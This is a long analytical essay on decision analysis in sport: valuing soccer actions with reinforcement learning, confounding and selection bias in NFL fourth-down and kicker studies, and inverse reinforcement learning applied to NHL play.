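A Q-function gives a value to every action available in a state, including those the player did not take. Liu and Schulte estimated one for professional ice hockey in 2018. Their neural network, as Fernández and colleagues describe it, had a memory for earlier events and was trained on the sequence of actions with the puck. In *Reinforcement Learning For Football Player Decision Making Analysis* (2022), Pulis and Bajada applied deep reinforcement learning to soccer. They used event and tracking data, so the value of a decision depends on where teammates and opponents are.

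In *Action valuation of on- and off-ball soccer players*, Nakahara, Tsutsui and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to players without the ball. They used 54 games from the Japanese league and gave each of ten attacking players 14 possible actions, including passing, shooting, sprinting and running in eight directions. The reward at the end of an attack is 1 for a goal, an estimated chance of scoring if there is no goal, and −1 if the opponents score straight afterwards.

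Their network learns by a method called SARSA, for state, action, reward, state, action. It adjusts its estimate for the present action towards the reward plus its estimate for the next action:

$$Q(s_t,a_t)\;\leftarrow\;r_{t+1}+Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

The next action is the one the player took, so the network learns values for the way players actually played, although the paper calls its target the optimal value function.

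The data contain few examples of most actions, so Nakahara and colleagues added a small term that raises the value of whatever the players did, on the assumption that professionals choose better than at random. The term raised the average value for players on the ball from 0.0008 to 0.0137, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from the data which version is better in practice. A pass may therefore have a high value partly because players tend to choose it, which would make the value a poor basis for judging whether that choice is right.

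### Value under typical play

Each of these numbers is the value of an action when typical play follows it. In the two-zone example, a shot from the box scores 16% of the time, while moving the ball leads to a goal 0.4 × 0.025 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 4% of the time. The box is worth 0.10 because players there shoot half the time and move the ball half the time. If they always shot, the box would be worth 0.16 and midfield 0.04, so the pass into the box would be worth 0.12 instead of 0.075. A midfielder therefore gets less credit for a good pass if players usually waste such passes.

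This calculation assumes that the extra shots would be as good as those already taken, but players who moved the ball instead of shooting may have had a defender in the way. *A Markov Framework for Learning and Reasoning About Strategies in Professional Soccer* (Van Roy, Robberechts and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by giving each additional shot a lower chance of scoring than the average for its location. It still estimates that teams would score roughly one more goal per season if they shot more often from outside the penalty area.

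They make only small changes to each team's observed policy rather than look for the best one. They argue that a team that always took the best action would be easy to predict, and that players are not perfect optimisers. This approach is sensible for advising a coach, but the values cannot show how far a team falls short of the best it could do.

The analyst also chooses the reward. Van Roy and colleagues set it to 1 for a goal and 0 for everything else. According to socceraction, one of the ideas behind xT is that players act to increase their team's chance of scoring. A model that assumes this can't be used to test it. A striker who shoots when a pass would be better may want goals for himself or may have misjudged the chance, but his action value is the same in both cases. A player who shields the ball near the corner flag to use up the last minute of a 1–0 win gets no credit under xT,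 though he is doing what his team wants.

### Reading values as causes

Coaches want to know what would have happened if a player had chosen differently. Soccermatics' *Evaluating actions*, an online lesson, reports a team's chance of scoring from different parts of the pitch in the 2019–20 Premier League. The chance is 37.7% with the ball right in front of the opponent's goal, 0.6% at the centre circle, and 2.5% in the team's own six-yard box. Passing from the centre circle back to the goalkeeper surely doesn't quadruple a team's chance of scoring. Teams often win the ball in their own six-yard box just after an opponent's attack has broken down, which may leave them room to counterattack. If so, the 2.5% reflects how the ball usually got there, and a team that passes it back on purpose would not get the same benefit.

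A causal interpretation requires comparable situations in which players chose differently, and enough examples of each choice. Statisticians call the first condition *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that the data include every factor that influenced both the choice and the outcome. They call the second *positivity*, meaning that players had some chance of choosing each option in every relevant situation.

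In *The Counterfactual Combine*, Susmann and D'Alessandro (2026) apply these conditions to the closely related question of how a set of attempts would have turned out if other players had taken them. Suppose that one kicker makes 95% of short field goals and 60% of long ones, and a second makes 97% and 65%. The second is better at both distances, but if 80% of the first kicker's attempts are short and only 40% of the second's are, the first has the higher overall rate, 88% to 78%. To compare them fairly, an analyst applies each kicker's rates to the same mix of attempts. If 60% of the kicks were short, the first would make 81% and the second 84%.

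Susmann and D'Alessandro's study covers 9,786 attempts from the 2013 to 2023 NFL seasons by the 46 kickers with at least 100 attempts each, who made 85.3% of them. They adjusted for distance, type of stadium, playing surface, temperature, wind, and whether the kick came in the last 30 seconds, then estimated the success rate each kicker would have had if he had taken all the attempts. Evan McPherson, Tyler Bass and Justin Tucker had the highest adjusted rates. Bass's was clearly higher than his raw rate, which suggests that he had faced harder kicks than most. Phil Dawson had the lowest adjusted rate, but the difference between him and many others was within the margin of error.

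They also compared each kicker, on the kicks he actually took, with a random replacement from the group. None was significantly worse than his replacement, probably because teams drop bad kickers before they reach 100 attempts.

Positivity is a practical problem because a coach may not let a weak kicker try from long range, and the few attempts that remain leave a wide margin of error. Confounding is harder to deal with because no test on the data can rule it out. A coach who sees his kicker struggling in the warm-up may decide to punt, so the record of long kicks may over-represent days when the kicker was in good form. The estimation method works if either the model of success or the model of who takes which kick is good, but a factor missing from both can still bias the estimates.

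Field goals are still an easy case, since a few recorded factors explain much of a kick's difficulty, while the difficulty of a soccer pass depends on what 21 other players are doing. A midfielder tries to pass between two defenders when he sees a gap, so such passes succeed more often in the record than they would if he tried them at random. Tracking data can capture the gap, but not a teammate's shout or a defender's sore ankle. Teammates also distort player ratings, because valuable actions are easier at a top club, as Decroos and colleagues note. Terner and Franks (2020) warn in *Modeling Player and Team Performance in Basketball* that confounding and selection bias make it difficult to draw causal conclusions from the statistics that predict winning, and the same problem affects fourth-down models.

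### The missing target of a failed pass

To judge a choice, an analyst has to know what the player was trying to do. Event data record where a failed pass ended, but not where the player aimed it.

Suppose a midfielder in the two-zone example aims ten passes at the box. Two arrive, and opponents intercept the other eight in midfield. Before the passes, his team's chances added up to 10 × 0.025 = 0.25 goals. Afterwards they add up to 2 × 0.10 = 0.20, so the passes lowered the total by 0.05 goals, even without counting counterattacks. An analyst who applies xT only to completed passes credits him with 2 × 0.075 = 0.15 goals. If she records every pass by the zone where it ended, passes into the box will always appear to succeed, because the intercepted ones are recorded as passes into midfield.

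Van Roy and colleagues point out that a pass's true target cannot be known without asking the player, so they try to infer it. For each team, they train a classifier on completed passes, which they assume reached their targets. The classifier uses a pass's starting zone and direction, the body part used, and the places where the previous three actions began to predict where the pass will end. For a failed pass, it estimates the probability that each zone on the pitch was the target.

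They then draw a straight line from the start of the pass, through the point where it failed, to the edge of the pitch, and rule out every zone off that line. If an opponent intercepted the pass, they also rule out the zones before the interception, because the intended receiver was presumably farther on. They rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 and count the pass as a fraction of an attempt at each remaining zone. They use simpler rules for crosses and dribbles, assuming that a cross was meant for somewhere within 2.5 metres of where it failed and a dribble for the zone in which the player lost the ball.

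The method assumes that the player sent the ball in the direction he intended. If he mishit it, his real target is not on the line. The method also assumes that failed passes have the same kinds of target as completed passes made in similar circumstances. This is doubtful for the most ambitious passes because so few of them succeed.

The researchers tested the predictions on completed passes left out of the training data. On one of their two grids, a standard measure of error fell from 0.98 for a simple baseline to 0.80 with the classifier and 0.52 once they had ruled out zones. But the line through a completed pass always runs through its true destination, so the test can't show how well the method handles mishit balls. It also provides little evidence about passes that are rarely completed.

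A project at the Vienna University of Economics and Business has the same problem. It scores a decision by subtracting the average value of the realistic options at that moment from the value of the pass. This separates the choice from the situation better than xT does, but the project models the options by where the ball ends up, which is not necessarily where the player meant to send it. Inferring a player's appetite for risk from such data therefore requires first guessing which risks he took.

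### Players without the ball

A soccer player spends about 87 of the 90 minutes without the ball, and defenders do much of their work by discouraging opponents from attempting passes. Two models from 2025 are designed to value this play without the ball.

*Expandable Decision-Making States for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning in Soccer Tactical Analysis* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2025) builds on the work of Nakahara and colleagues. The earlier model used only the players' positions and speeds, and it included shooting among the actions available to players without the ball. The new model adds descriptions that a coach would recognise, such as how soon the nearest opponent could reach a player or block a pass to him. It also restricts passing, dribbling and shooting to the player with the ball.

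*Better Prevent than Tackle* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of defenders' play. The model credits the defending team with any expected possession value the attacking team loses, and divides that credit among the defending team's players. Each defender's *responsibility* for a pass is the probability that he would get the ball if the pass failed.

In one of their examples, the attacking team's value was 0.0032 before a pass. A defender intercepted it, which gave his own team a value of 0.0158, so the defence gained 0.0190 in all. The pass had a 54.8% chance of success. Kim and colleagues reason that the defenders' positions had already lowered that chance from about 100% to 54.8%, and that the interceptor removed the rest. He therefore gets 54.8% of the gain outright. The defenders share the other 45.2% according to responsibility, and his responsibility was 0.210:

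$$0.548\times0.0190+0.210\times0.452\times0.0190\approx0.012$$

A teammate with a responsibility of 0.467 gets 0.004 without touching the ball. If the attacker completes a harmless pass because the dangerous ones looked too risky, the defenders covering those options share the credit, and they share the blame if he completes a dangerous pass.

There are no true values to check these models against, so researchers test them indirectly. Nakahara and colleagues compared their model's values for 14 players at one club with other measures. The values had a strong negative correlation with goals scored over the season (−0.76) and a weak negative one with experts' match ratings (−0.22). They concluded that the model favours defenders who pass a lot and contribute to goals indirectly. That may be true, but a strong positive correlation with goals would presumably also have been taken as support for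 the model, so the comparison could hardly have counted against it.

Ide and colleagues report that their model predicts players' actions better than the baseline and has a lower temporal-difference error, which measures inconsistency between the values at successive moments. Predicting players' actions accurately does not show whether those actions are good choices. A low temporal-difference error does not show that the values are correct either, because a model that valued every action at zero would have no such error except at the rare moments when a reward arrives.

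Kim and colleagues trained their model on one season of the Dutch league and tested it on the next. Defenders with more credit per minute tended to have higher market values, while a score based only on tackles and similar actions had no such link. This is good evidence that the model measures something scouts also see, but weaker evidence that it credits the right defender, because a rich club's defenders have high market values and may also face fewer dangerous attacks. The rule that gives the interceptor 54.8% of the gain is a reasonable convention, but no match result could show that it is correct.

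## Fourth-down decisions and the context the data leave out

Analysts have argued since at least 1978 that football coaches kick too often on fourth down. If they are right, well-paid experts keep making a serious mistake in public, and anyone who infers a coach's aims from his choices has to allow for it. Later work also finds that coaches kick too often, but it has reduced the estimated size of the mistake, partly because the public data leave out information that every coach can see.

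### Romer's evidence against the coaches

Economists often assume that firms maximise profits, because competition should drive out those that don't. *Do Firms Maximize?* (Romer 2005; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2006) tested this assumption on fourth downs. A football team's strategy affects its profits almost entirely through its chance of winning, so a team that wants profits should make the choices that win most often. Coaches also had strong reasons to choose well. They earned about $3 million a year on average and could watch their rivals face the same decision, and more than a fifth of their jobs changed hands each year.

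Romer used 732 games from the 1998 to 2000 seasons and looked only at first quarters, when the score and the clock matter least. He first estimated the value of a first down at each yard line. That value is the net points scored before the next such situation, plus the value of that next situation, with its sign reversed if the opponent has the ball. A first down on a team's own 1-yard line was worth −1.6 points, and one on its own 15 was worth about zero. From there, the value rose by a point about every 18 yards.

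The second step was to value the options. Romer valued kicking by averaging what followed 2,560 actual kicks. Teams had gone for it only 118 times, too few to learn from, so Romer took 4,733 third-down plays and calculated what each would have been worth on fourth down.

By these estimates, a team in its own half should go for it with less than about four yards to gain. Around the opponent's 33-yard line, where a field goal is long and a punt gains little ground, it should go for it with almost ten to gain. But coaches kicked on 959 of the 1,068 fourth downs where going for it had the higher average value, and they went for it on 9 of the 1,604 where kicking was better.

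The clearest case is fourth down two yards from the opponent's end zone. A field goal is almost certain to bring three points, and a touchdown attempt has about a three-in-seven chance of bringing seven, so the two are worth the same in immediate points. But if the attempt fails, the opponent starts two yards from its own end zone, while after a score it receives a kickoff and starts much farther up the field. Once Romer counted field position, the attempt was worth making if it had more than an 18% chance of success. The actual chance was about 45%. All nine teams in this position kicked, and each lowered its chance of winning by about three percentage points.

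Few fourth downs are like that one. Romer estimated that better fourth-down choices over a whole game would raise a team's chance of winning by 2.1 percentage points, which amounts to slightly more than one extra win every three seasons.

### Romer's answers to the obvious objections

Romer's values are in points rather than wins. To see whether the difference matters early in a game, Romer paired first-half scores from different games to make 26,718 synthetic final scores. An extra three points in the first quarter raised the chance of winning by 6.8 percentage points, and an extra seven raised it by 16.2. In terms of winning, a touchdown was therefore worth 2.4 field goals, slightly more than the 2.33 ratio of their point values, so measuring in points had not overvalued touchdowns. Romer also looked for a loss of momentum after very bad plays and found none.

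A more serious objection is that coaches know things Romer's averages leave out, such as the state of their offence, the opponent's defence and the weather that day. Romer replied that such knowledge ought to favour going for it about as often as it favours kicking. In their own half, coaches faced 512 fourth downs on which the averages favoured going for it, and they did so 7 times. To explain this, their private knowledge would have to have favoured kicking on nearly all of the others. Coaches would then have gone for it only when they knew their chances were unusually good, so those attempts should have gone far better than average. Romer compared the results of 1,338 fourth-down attempts, from all parts of the game except the last two minutes of each half, with predictions based on third downs, and found practically no difference.

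I find the first half of this reply stronger than the second.

Some of the 1,338 attempts were made by coaches who thought they had a good chance, and others by coaches who were losing and had little choice. If the first group succeeds more often than average and the second less often, the overall success rate can look normal even though hidden information affected both groups.

Third downs may also be a poor guide to fourth downs. Adams (2006), in *Estimating the Value of “Going For It” (When No One Does)*, reanalysed Romer's data with this in mind. A team that fails on third down can still kick, while a team that fails on fourth down hands over the ball, so a long gain is worth less relative to a short one on fourth down than on third. Romer had worked out an example for a team with two yards to go on its own 30-yard line. On third down, gaining 15 yards instead of none was worth 1.4 times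 as much as gaining two, and on fourth down it was worth 1.2 times as much. Romer thought the change too small to affect how teams play.

Adams modelled each down as a game in which the offence and defence simultaneously choose whether to prepare for a pass or a run. Adams used third-down data to estimate the chance of success for each pair of choices, then solved for how both sides should play on fourth down. The resulting success rates were low enough that teams should generally kick in their own half, as they do. However, the model assumes that every successful pass gains 15 yards and every successful run gains just enough for the first down. Adams also tried a statistical correction for coaches' choices and 535 simulated plays in the video game *Madden NFL 07*, and both gave results broadly in line with Romer's. The game model is therefore a reason to be cautious about Romer's success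 rates, but it does not refute them.

Adams also complained in a footnote that the data did not separate "fourth and inches" from a full fourth-and-1. Adams thought the difference was very important, based on watching football.

### The distance a coach can see

In 2019, Yam and Lopez compared teams that kicked on fourth down with similar teams that went for it. They matched kicks with attempts that had similar *propensity scores*. A propensity score is the estimated probability that a team goes for it, given its recorded circumstances. Lopez (2019) writes in *Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* that the propensity scores drew on 17 variables, including field position, time, score and timeouts. Yam and Lopez used the matched attempts to estimate what the kicking teams had given up, and found that a more aggressive strategy would be worth about 0.4 wins per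 team per year.

The comparison is fair only if the 17 variables include every confounder, and Lopez then found that they omit one, the exact distance to a first down. The public record gives this distance as a whole number, and scorers are supposed to list anything under two yards as fourth-and-1. A coach, however, can see whether the ball is touching the first-down line or well over a yard short of it.

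Since 2016 the NFL has tracked players with radio chips in their shoulder pads, and it also tracks the ball. Lopez used the ball's position to measure the exact distance on fourth downs from 2017 to 2019. On plays listed as fourth-and-1, teams that went for it typically needed 0.70 yards, and teams that kicked needed 0.98. On fourth-and-2 the gap was much smaller, with medians of 1.98 and 2.06.

A gap of 0.28 yards, about ten inches, matters because the chance of converting falls steeply over the first yard or two. Teams with inches to go went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on about 79% of those attempts. In long fourth-and-1 situations, they went for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on about 55% of attempts.

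Those four rates are enough to show how the error arises. Suppose a season has 400 plays listed as fourth-and-1, half of them with inches to go and half of them long. Coaches go for it on 140 of the short ones and 60 of the long ones. Their success rate is

$$\frac{140\times0.79+60\times0.55}{200}\approx0.72$$

An analyst who sees only "fourth-and-1" would expect the teams that kicked to have succeeded 72% of the time as well. But they faced 60 short plays and 140 long ones, so their rate would have been

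$$\frac{60\times0.79+140\times0.55}{200}\approx0.62$$

The analyst overestimates their chances by ten percentage points, even though every number in the record is correct by its own rounding rule.

Lopez then repeated the matching study on the 2017 to 2019 seasons, first with the rounded distance and then with the exact one.

| Distance used | Extra wins per team per year | Extra win probability per play | 95% interval per play |
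|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | 0.35 | 3.8 points | 2.6 to 4.9 |
| Exact | 0.22 | 2.2 points | 0.6 to 3.4 |

The fall from the original 0.4 to 0.35 may reflect coaches having begun to go for it more often. The fall from 0.35 to 0.22 comes from the distance alone, a rounded variable that accounted for roughly 40% of the apparent benefit.

Lopez counts Romer among the earlier authors whose findings the rounding probably inflated, but the problem seems less serious for Romer's work. Teams almost always run a play on third down, whatever the distance, so coaches' choices did not skew Romer's third-down sample towards short distances. The rounding distorts results most when an analyst relies on attempts that coaches chose to make.

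### Why matching made the imbalance worse

Matching on 17 variables increased the hidden difference in distance between attempts and kicks. Among plays with similar propensity scores, the gap in exact distance was nearly always larger than the overall 0.28 yards. Where the recorded circumstances made an attempt unlikely, the teams that went for it were more than half a yard closer to the first down than the teams that kicked.

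Two coaches who choose differently in the same recorded circumstances must differ in something the data leave out. If a team goes for it early in a close game, deep in its own half, it is most likely because it needed only a few inches. Without matching, the score and the clock explain some of the difference between attempts and kicks. Matching removes those reasons, so unrecorded reasons account for more of the difference that remains.

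The 400 invented plays show the effect if half come in ordinary situations and half in urgent ones, such as when a team is behind late in the game.

| Situation | Distance | Went for it | Kicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Inches | 45 | 55 |
| Ordinary | Long | 5 | 95 |
| Urgent | Inches | 95 | 5 |
| Urgent | Long | 55 | 45 |

Across all 400 plays, 70% of the attempts and 30% of the kicks came with inches to go, a gap of 40 percentage points. These shares were 90% and 37% in ordinary situations and 63% and 10% in urgent ones, a gap of 53 points in both. An analyst who compares ordinary attempts with ordinary kicks would predict a success rate of 77% for teams whose true rate was 64%. Controlling for urgency increases her error from ten points to thirteen.

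In this example urgency affects only the choice, so controlling for it only does harm. *On a Class of Bias-Amplifying Variables that Endanger Effect Estimates* (2012) discusses the general result that, in linear models, controlling for a variable that influences the choice but has no other link to the outcome always increases any existing confounding bias. Many researchers had believed that controlling for more variables could do no harm.

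Real scores and clocks also affect who wins, so leaving them out of a fourth-down study would introduce a worse error than the one it avoided. This is why Lopez says only that the matching potentially worsened the bias. An analyst can't tell from the matched data whether balancing the recorded variables removed more bias than it added by making the unrecorded ones less balanced. Lopez could tell that the hidden gap had widened only because the league had measured it.

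### Attempts by choice and attempts by necessity

The hidden exact distance makes attempts look too promising. Other hidden factors can make them look worse than they are, depending on why the coach went for it. Daly-Grafstein, in *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, treats this as a missing-data problem, since nobody sees what would have happened if teams had gone for it on the fourth downs when they kicked. The study fits a Heckman selection model to all fourth downs from 2014 to 2021.

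A model of this kind has two parts, one for the choice and one for the result:

$$\text{go if } a(x)+u>0,\qquad \text{succeed if } b(x)+v>0$$

Here *x* stands for the recorded circumstances, *u* for everything unrecorded that inclines the coach to go for it, and *v* for everything unrecorded that helps the play succeed. The analyst sees success or failure only when the coach went for it, that is, when *u* was high enough. If *u* and *v* are unrelated, this selection does not bias the success rate. If they rise together, the recorded attempts had a better chance of success than the plays on which teams kicked would have had, so the success rate is too high to apply to those plays. It is too low if one tends to rise as the other falls.

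Daly-Grafstein found that the correlation was positive when a coach had more than one reasonable option, as one would expect if coaches go for it when they know something encouraging. It was negative when the state of the game forced teams to go for it, because weaker teams are more often behind and out of options. The raw success rates are therefore too high on fourth-and-short, where many attempts are voluntary, and too low on fourth-and-long, where most teams go for it only because they must.

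An invented example illustrates the second error. Suppose that half the teams in a league are strong and convert fourth-and-10 35% of the time, while the other half are weak and convert 25% of the time. Suppose also that weak teams make four fifths of the attempts because they are usually the ones losing late. The recorded success rate will be 27%, although the true average across teams is 30%.

Real data show a small effect in the same direction. Brill and Wyner (2024), in *Fourth Down Conversion Frequencies Are Higher Than You Think*, found that teams converted 42.7% of their fourth-and-5 attempts from 2006 to 2021. On average, bookmakers rated the teams making those attempts 1.7 points worse than their opponents. After adjusting for this difference and counting only the first attempt in each drive, Brill and Wyner estimated that evenly matched teams would convert 43.7% of the time.

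These findings also weaken Romer's check on private knowledge. Romer found that fourth-down attempts did about as well as third-down plays would predict, but that result was an average over all distances, so better-than-predicted results on short attempts could have offset worse-than-predicted results on long ones. Adams's own selection model changed the estimated success rates by at most about two percentage points, but it used a single correlation for all situations, so the opposite biases may have partly cancelled there too.

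The correction in a selection model depends on the assumed shape of the distribution of *u* and *v*, because the data don't show how going for it would have turned out on the plays where teams kicked. Adams recommended caution for this reason. Daly-Grafstein's account of the direction of the biases is convincing because it fits what is known about when teams go for it, but the exact size of any correction is less trustworthy.

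### How sure a recommendation can be

Even without confounding, an analyst would still have to estimate win probability from a limited number of games. Brill and colleagues measured how much this matters by *bootstrapping*, which means drawing new datasets at random from the original to see how far the results change. They drew games with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and did the same with the drives within each game. They made 101 such datasets and fitted the whole fourth-down model to each.

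If nearly all 101 models favour the same option, the recommendation doesn't depend much on which games happened to be in the data. Brill and colleagues call a recommendation confident when at least 83% of the models agree with it, and uncertain when fewer than 67% do. Of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had a confident recommendation and 27% had an uncertain one.

Part of this uncertainty arises because plays from the same game share one result. Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Exploring the difficulty of estimating win probability*, studied the effect in a made-up version of football simple enough to calculate the true win probabilities. The ball moves one step left or right at random on each of 56 plays, and a touchdown counts one point. A model trained on 4,101 of these games was only as accurate as one trained on about half as much data with independent results. Its intervals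 had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average to contain the true win probability 90% of the time.

On most fourth downs, the difference between the options is smaller than that. In the real data, the better option had an estimated advantage of less than one percentage point on 44% of fourth downs, and of less than four points on 87%. A small advantage can still be reliable, because errors in the model often affect both options alike. When the Ravens faced a fourth down against the New York Jets in the first week of 2022, punting had an estimated advantage of only 1.3 points, but the 90% interval ran from 0 to 3 and punting was the better option in most of the models.

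### A break-even chance for the Patriots

In November 2023 the New England Patriots trailed the Indianapolis Colts by four points midway through the third quarter. They had fourth-and-3, 17 yards from the end zone. Ben Baldwin, an analyst who publishes automatic fourth-down recommendations, rated going for it a "strong" choice, with an estimated gain of 3.6 percentage points over a field goal. Brill and colleagues put the gain at 1.1 points, using these estimates:

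| Outcome | Patriots' chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Go for it and succeed | 49.9% |
| Go for it and fail | 32.5% |
| Try a field goal (90% likely to succeed) | 39.7% |

The *break-even chance* is the probability of success at which going for it and kicking are equally good. If the attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the Patriots win with probability 32.5 + 17.4*p* in percentage terms, because success is worth 17.4 points more than failure. Setting this equal to 39.7 gives

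$$p^{*}=\frac{39.7-32.5}{49.9-32.5}=\frac{7.2}{17.4}\approx0.41$$

Brill and colleagues estimated that going for it had a 48% chance of success, which gave it a win probability of 40.8%, compared with 39.7% for the field goal. But the field goal was better in 44% of their bootstrapped models, and the 90% interval for the gain from going for it ran from −4 to +5 percentage points.

Now suppose the coach knows that his best receiver has a sore hamstring and so lowers the chance of success by eight percentage points, to 40%. Going for it then wins 0.40 × 49.9 + 0.60 × 32.5 = 39.5% of the time, slightly less than the field goal, so kicking becomes the better choice.

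Eight percentage points is a sizeable difference. In Brill and Wyner's model of fourth-and-5, the success rate of a 14-point favourite is only seven percentage points higher than that of a 14-point underdog. But several smaller facts can add up to the same difference. If the coach is sure his kicker won't miss from this range, the field goal is worth 40.6% instead of 39.7%, and the break-even chance rises to 47%. Kicking is then right if slightly bad news about his offence lowers the chance of success from 48% to 46%.

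The choice of play can matter more than any of this. Brill and colleagues mention the Philadelphia Eagles' "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind. On fourth-and-1, it succeeds far more often than the league's average play. When a coach chooses to kick, the public data do not record which play he considered running instead.

An analyst who doesn't know about the hamstring would misread a kick here, just as one who doesn't know about Jackson's cramps would misread the Ravens' punt. An analyst can therefore infer very little about a coach's aims from a single decision with a margin this narrow.

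But private knowledge can also favour going for it. A coach with a good play ready might put his chance of converting at 55%, and going for it would then win 42.1% of the time. If coaches' private estimates were scattered evenly around 48%, they should go for it more than half the time in situations like this one, but Brill and colleagues estimate that a typical coach kicks 85% of the time.

### How much of the gap survives

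Brill and colleagues, who set out to show that analysts are overconfident, still conclude that coaches are too conservative. They looked only at the fourth downs from 2018 to 2022 on which they had a confident recommendation. When the recommendation was to kick, coaches made the right choice 91% of the time. When it was to go for it, they did so only 49% of the time. (John Harbaugh, whose late punt against Buffalo drew so much criticism, was among the coaches who agreed with the confident recommendations most often.)

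Part of this difference arises because many of the plays on which a team should kick are obvious, such as fourth-and-15 deep in its own half. Bootstrapping accounts only for the luck of which games are in the data. All 101 histories contain the same rounded distances and lack the same play calls, so every model can be wrong in the same direction. Some of the kicks that Brill and colleagues count as errors came on long fourth-and-1s and might be correct under a model that uses the exact distance.

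Hidden context is unlikely to explain all of these decisions. Romer's fourth down at the 2-yard line had a break-even chance of 18% and a success rate of about 45%, and no plausible private knowledge would account for that difference for all nine teams. In another of Romer's cases, fourth-and-1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines, teams kicked about half the time. The break-even chance there was 39%, well below even the 55% success rate that Lopez found for long fourth-and-1s.

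Brill and colleagues also note that success rates have not fallen as teams have gone for it more often. If coaches had previously gone for it only on their best chances, the additional attempts should have succeeded less often. Better offences could have offset some of the expected drop, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that coaches were right to kick on most of those plays.

Lopez's 0.22 wins a year is the best single estimate of the gain that remains after accounting for exact distance. It is about three fifths of the figure with rounded distances, and amounts to one extra win every four or five seasons. The interval for the gain per play, from 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points, excludes zero but leaves the size very uncertain. Accounting for other hidden factors could lower the estimate on short fourth downs, where coaches go for it when conditions favor them, and raise it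 on long ones, where most recorded attempts come from weaker teams that had no choice.

Any remaining tendency to kick too often could come from underestimating the chance of converting, rather than from a preference for safety or a fear of being fired. Brill and Wyner were surprised by their model's success rates on fourth-and-5 and would have guessed about a third. An NFL front-office worker also guessed much too low, and nine members of a fantasy football league gave a median guess of 37%, when the actual figure is about 43%. The sample is tiny and informal, and includes no coaches. But a coach who underestimated the Patriots' chance by a similar amount would have put it at about 42%, almost exactly the break-even point, and could have kicked while caring only about winning.

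## Reward functions recovered from professional play

The fourth-down studies measure how well coaches choose, on the assumption that they want to win. Researchers can instead assume that professionals choose well and infer what they want. Luo, Schulte and Poupart (2020) applied this approach to a season of National Hockey League (NHL) play in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Team Sports*. The recovered reward function fitted the play far better than a reward for goals alone, but the algorithm failed to learn that goals matter.

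The practical aim of Luo and colleagues was to rank players. Ratings based only on goals give most of the credit to actions near the net, and therefore to forwards. They hoped that a reward function learned from professional play would also credit the many actions between goals.

### Turning hockey into a decision problem

The Sportlogiq data cover 4,534,017 events from 1,202 games in the 2018–19 season, involving 979 players on 31 teams. Each event record shows who had the puck, where and when, and which of 27 types of action he took, such as a pass, a shot or a body check. Luo and colleagues reduced each situation to five features: the goal difference, which team has more players on the ice, the period, whether the acting team is at home, and which of six regions of the rink the puck is in. These features allow at most 1,836 combinations, so each covers about 2,500 events on average.

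This description omits much of what a hockey player sees, including where the other players are and how much of the period is left. Because it divides the rink into only six regions, a puck right in front of the net can share a state with a puck in the corner. A player who shoots from in front of the net and passes from the corner is responding to his chance of scoring, but in these data he seems to choose between shooting and passing at random.

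Hockey also has two teams, while ordinary IRL has one decision maker. Luo and colleagues counted how often away teams took each action in each state and treated those frequencies as part of the home team's environment. For example, if away teams break up a fifth of the attacks from some region, the home team's attacks from there have a 20% risk of being broken up. After learning a reward function for the home team, the researchers swapped the roles to learn one for the away team. They did not need to repeat the process, because the frequencies come directly from the data and do not change. They proved that any home policy has the same value in the one-team problem as in the two-team game, provided the away team's policy stays fixed.

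If home teams started shooting at every opportunity, defenders would crowd the shooter, and the old frequencies would overstate his chances of scoring. The method allows opponents to change over time, but it assumes that each side already plays about as well as it can against what the other side does. Luo and colleagues consider this realistic because teams can observe their opponents' behaviour and successful ones exploit its weaknesses. They also pooled all clubs into one generic home team and one generic away team, so their results don't show any differences between the clubs' aims.

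### Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

For the learning itself, the researchers used an algorithm from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who developed it to learn which routes Pittsburgh taxi drivers prefer. The analyst describes each state *s* by a list of features *f*(*s*) and assumes that its reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights θ. The reward for a whole sequence ζ, such as a taxi trip or a stretch of hockey, is the total over its states. The probability of a sequence rises exponentially with that total:

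$$P(\zeta\mid\theta)\;\propto\;e^{\sum_{s\in\zeta}\theta\cdot f(s)}\;\prod_t p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The product at the end accounts for luck because it is the probability that the actions led where they did. The rest is Boltzmann rationality applied to whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

The difference matters when some routes share a street. Suppose three equally good routes lead to the airport, and two of them begin on the same street. A model that applies the Boltzmann formula at each junction, using the value of the best route from there, predicts that half the drivers will take the separate route and a quarter will take each of the others. The formula above predicts that a third will take each route.

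The exponential form comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many probability distributions over routes would reproduce the drivers' average mileage on each kind of road. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one that spreads probability as evenly as those averages allow, because any other would add preferences that the averages don't support.

The analyst then looks for the weights that make the observed sequences most probable. The gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the fit, has a simple form:

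$$\nabla L(\theta)=\tilde f-\sum_s D_s\,f(s)$$

Here *f̃* is the average count of each feature in the record, and *D* is the predicted number of visits to each state under the current weights. If players spend more time in a region than predicted, the analyst raises that region's weight.

In an invented example, teams can play a possession in only two ways. The first includes three moments in the attacking region and the second includes one, and teams choose the first 80% of the time. The observed average is therefore 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 moments. With a weight of zero on these moments, both ways are equally likely and the predicted average is 2, so the weight has to rise. At 0.69, the first way is four times as likely and the predicted average matches the observed 2.6, so the search stops.

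With a realistic number of states, there are too many sequences to list, so the algorithm works backwards from the end to find how attractive each state is. It turns this into a probability for each action, then works forwards with those probabilities to calculate the expected number of visits to each state. The analyst adjusts the weights and repeats this until the expected counts match the observed ones.

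This *feature matching* guarantees that if the demonstrators' true reward is a linear function of only the listed features, a policy that matches their feature counts earns as much of that reward as they do, whatever the true weights are. The guarantee is useful for building a navigation system but less useful for learning what the drivers care about, because it holds even if the recovered weights are wrong.

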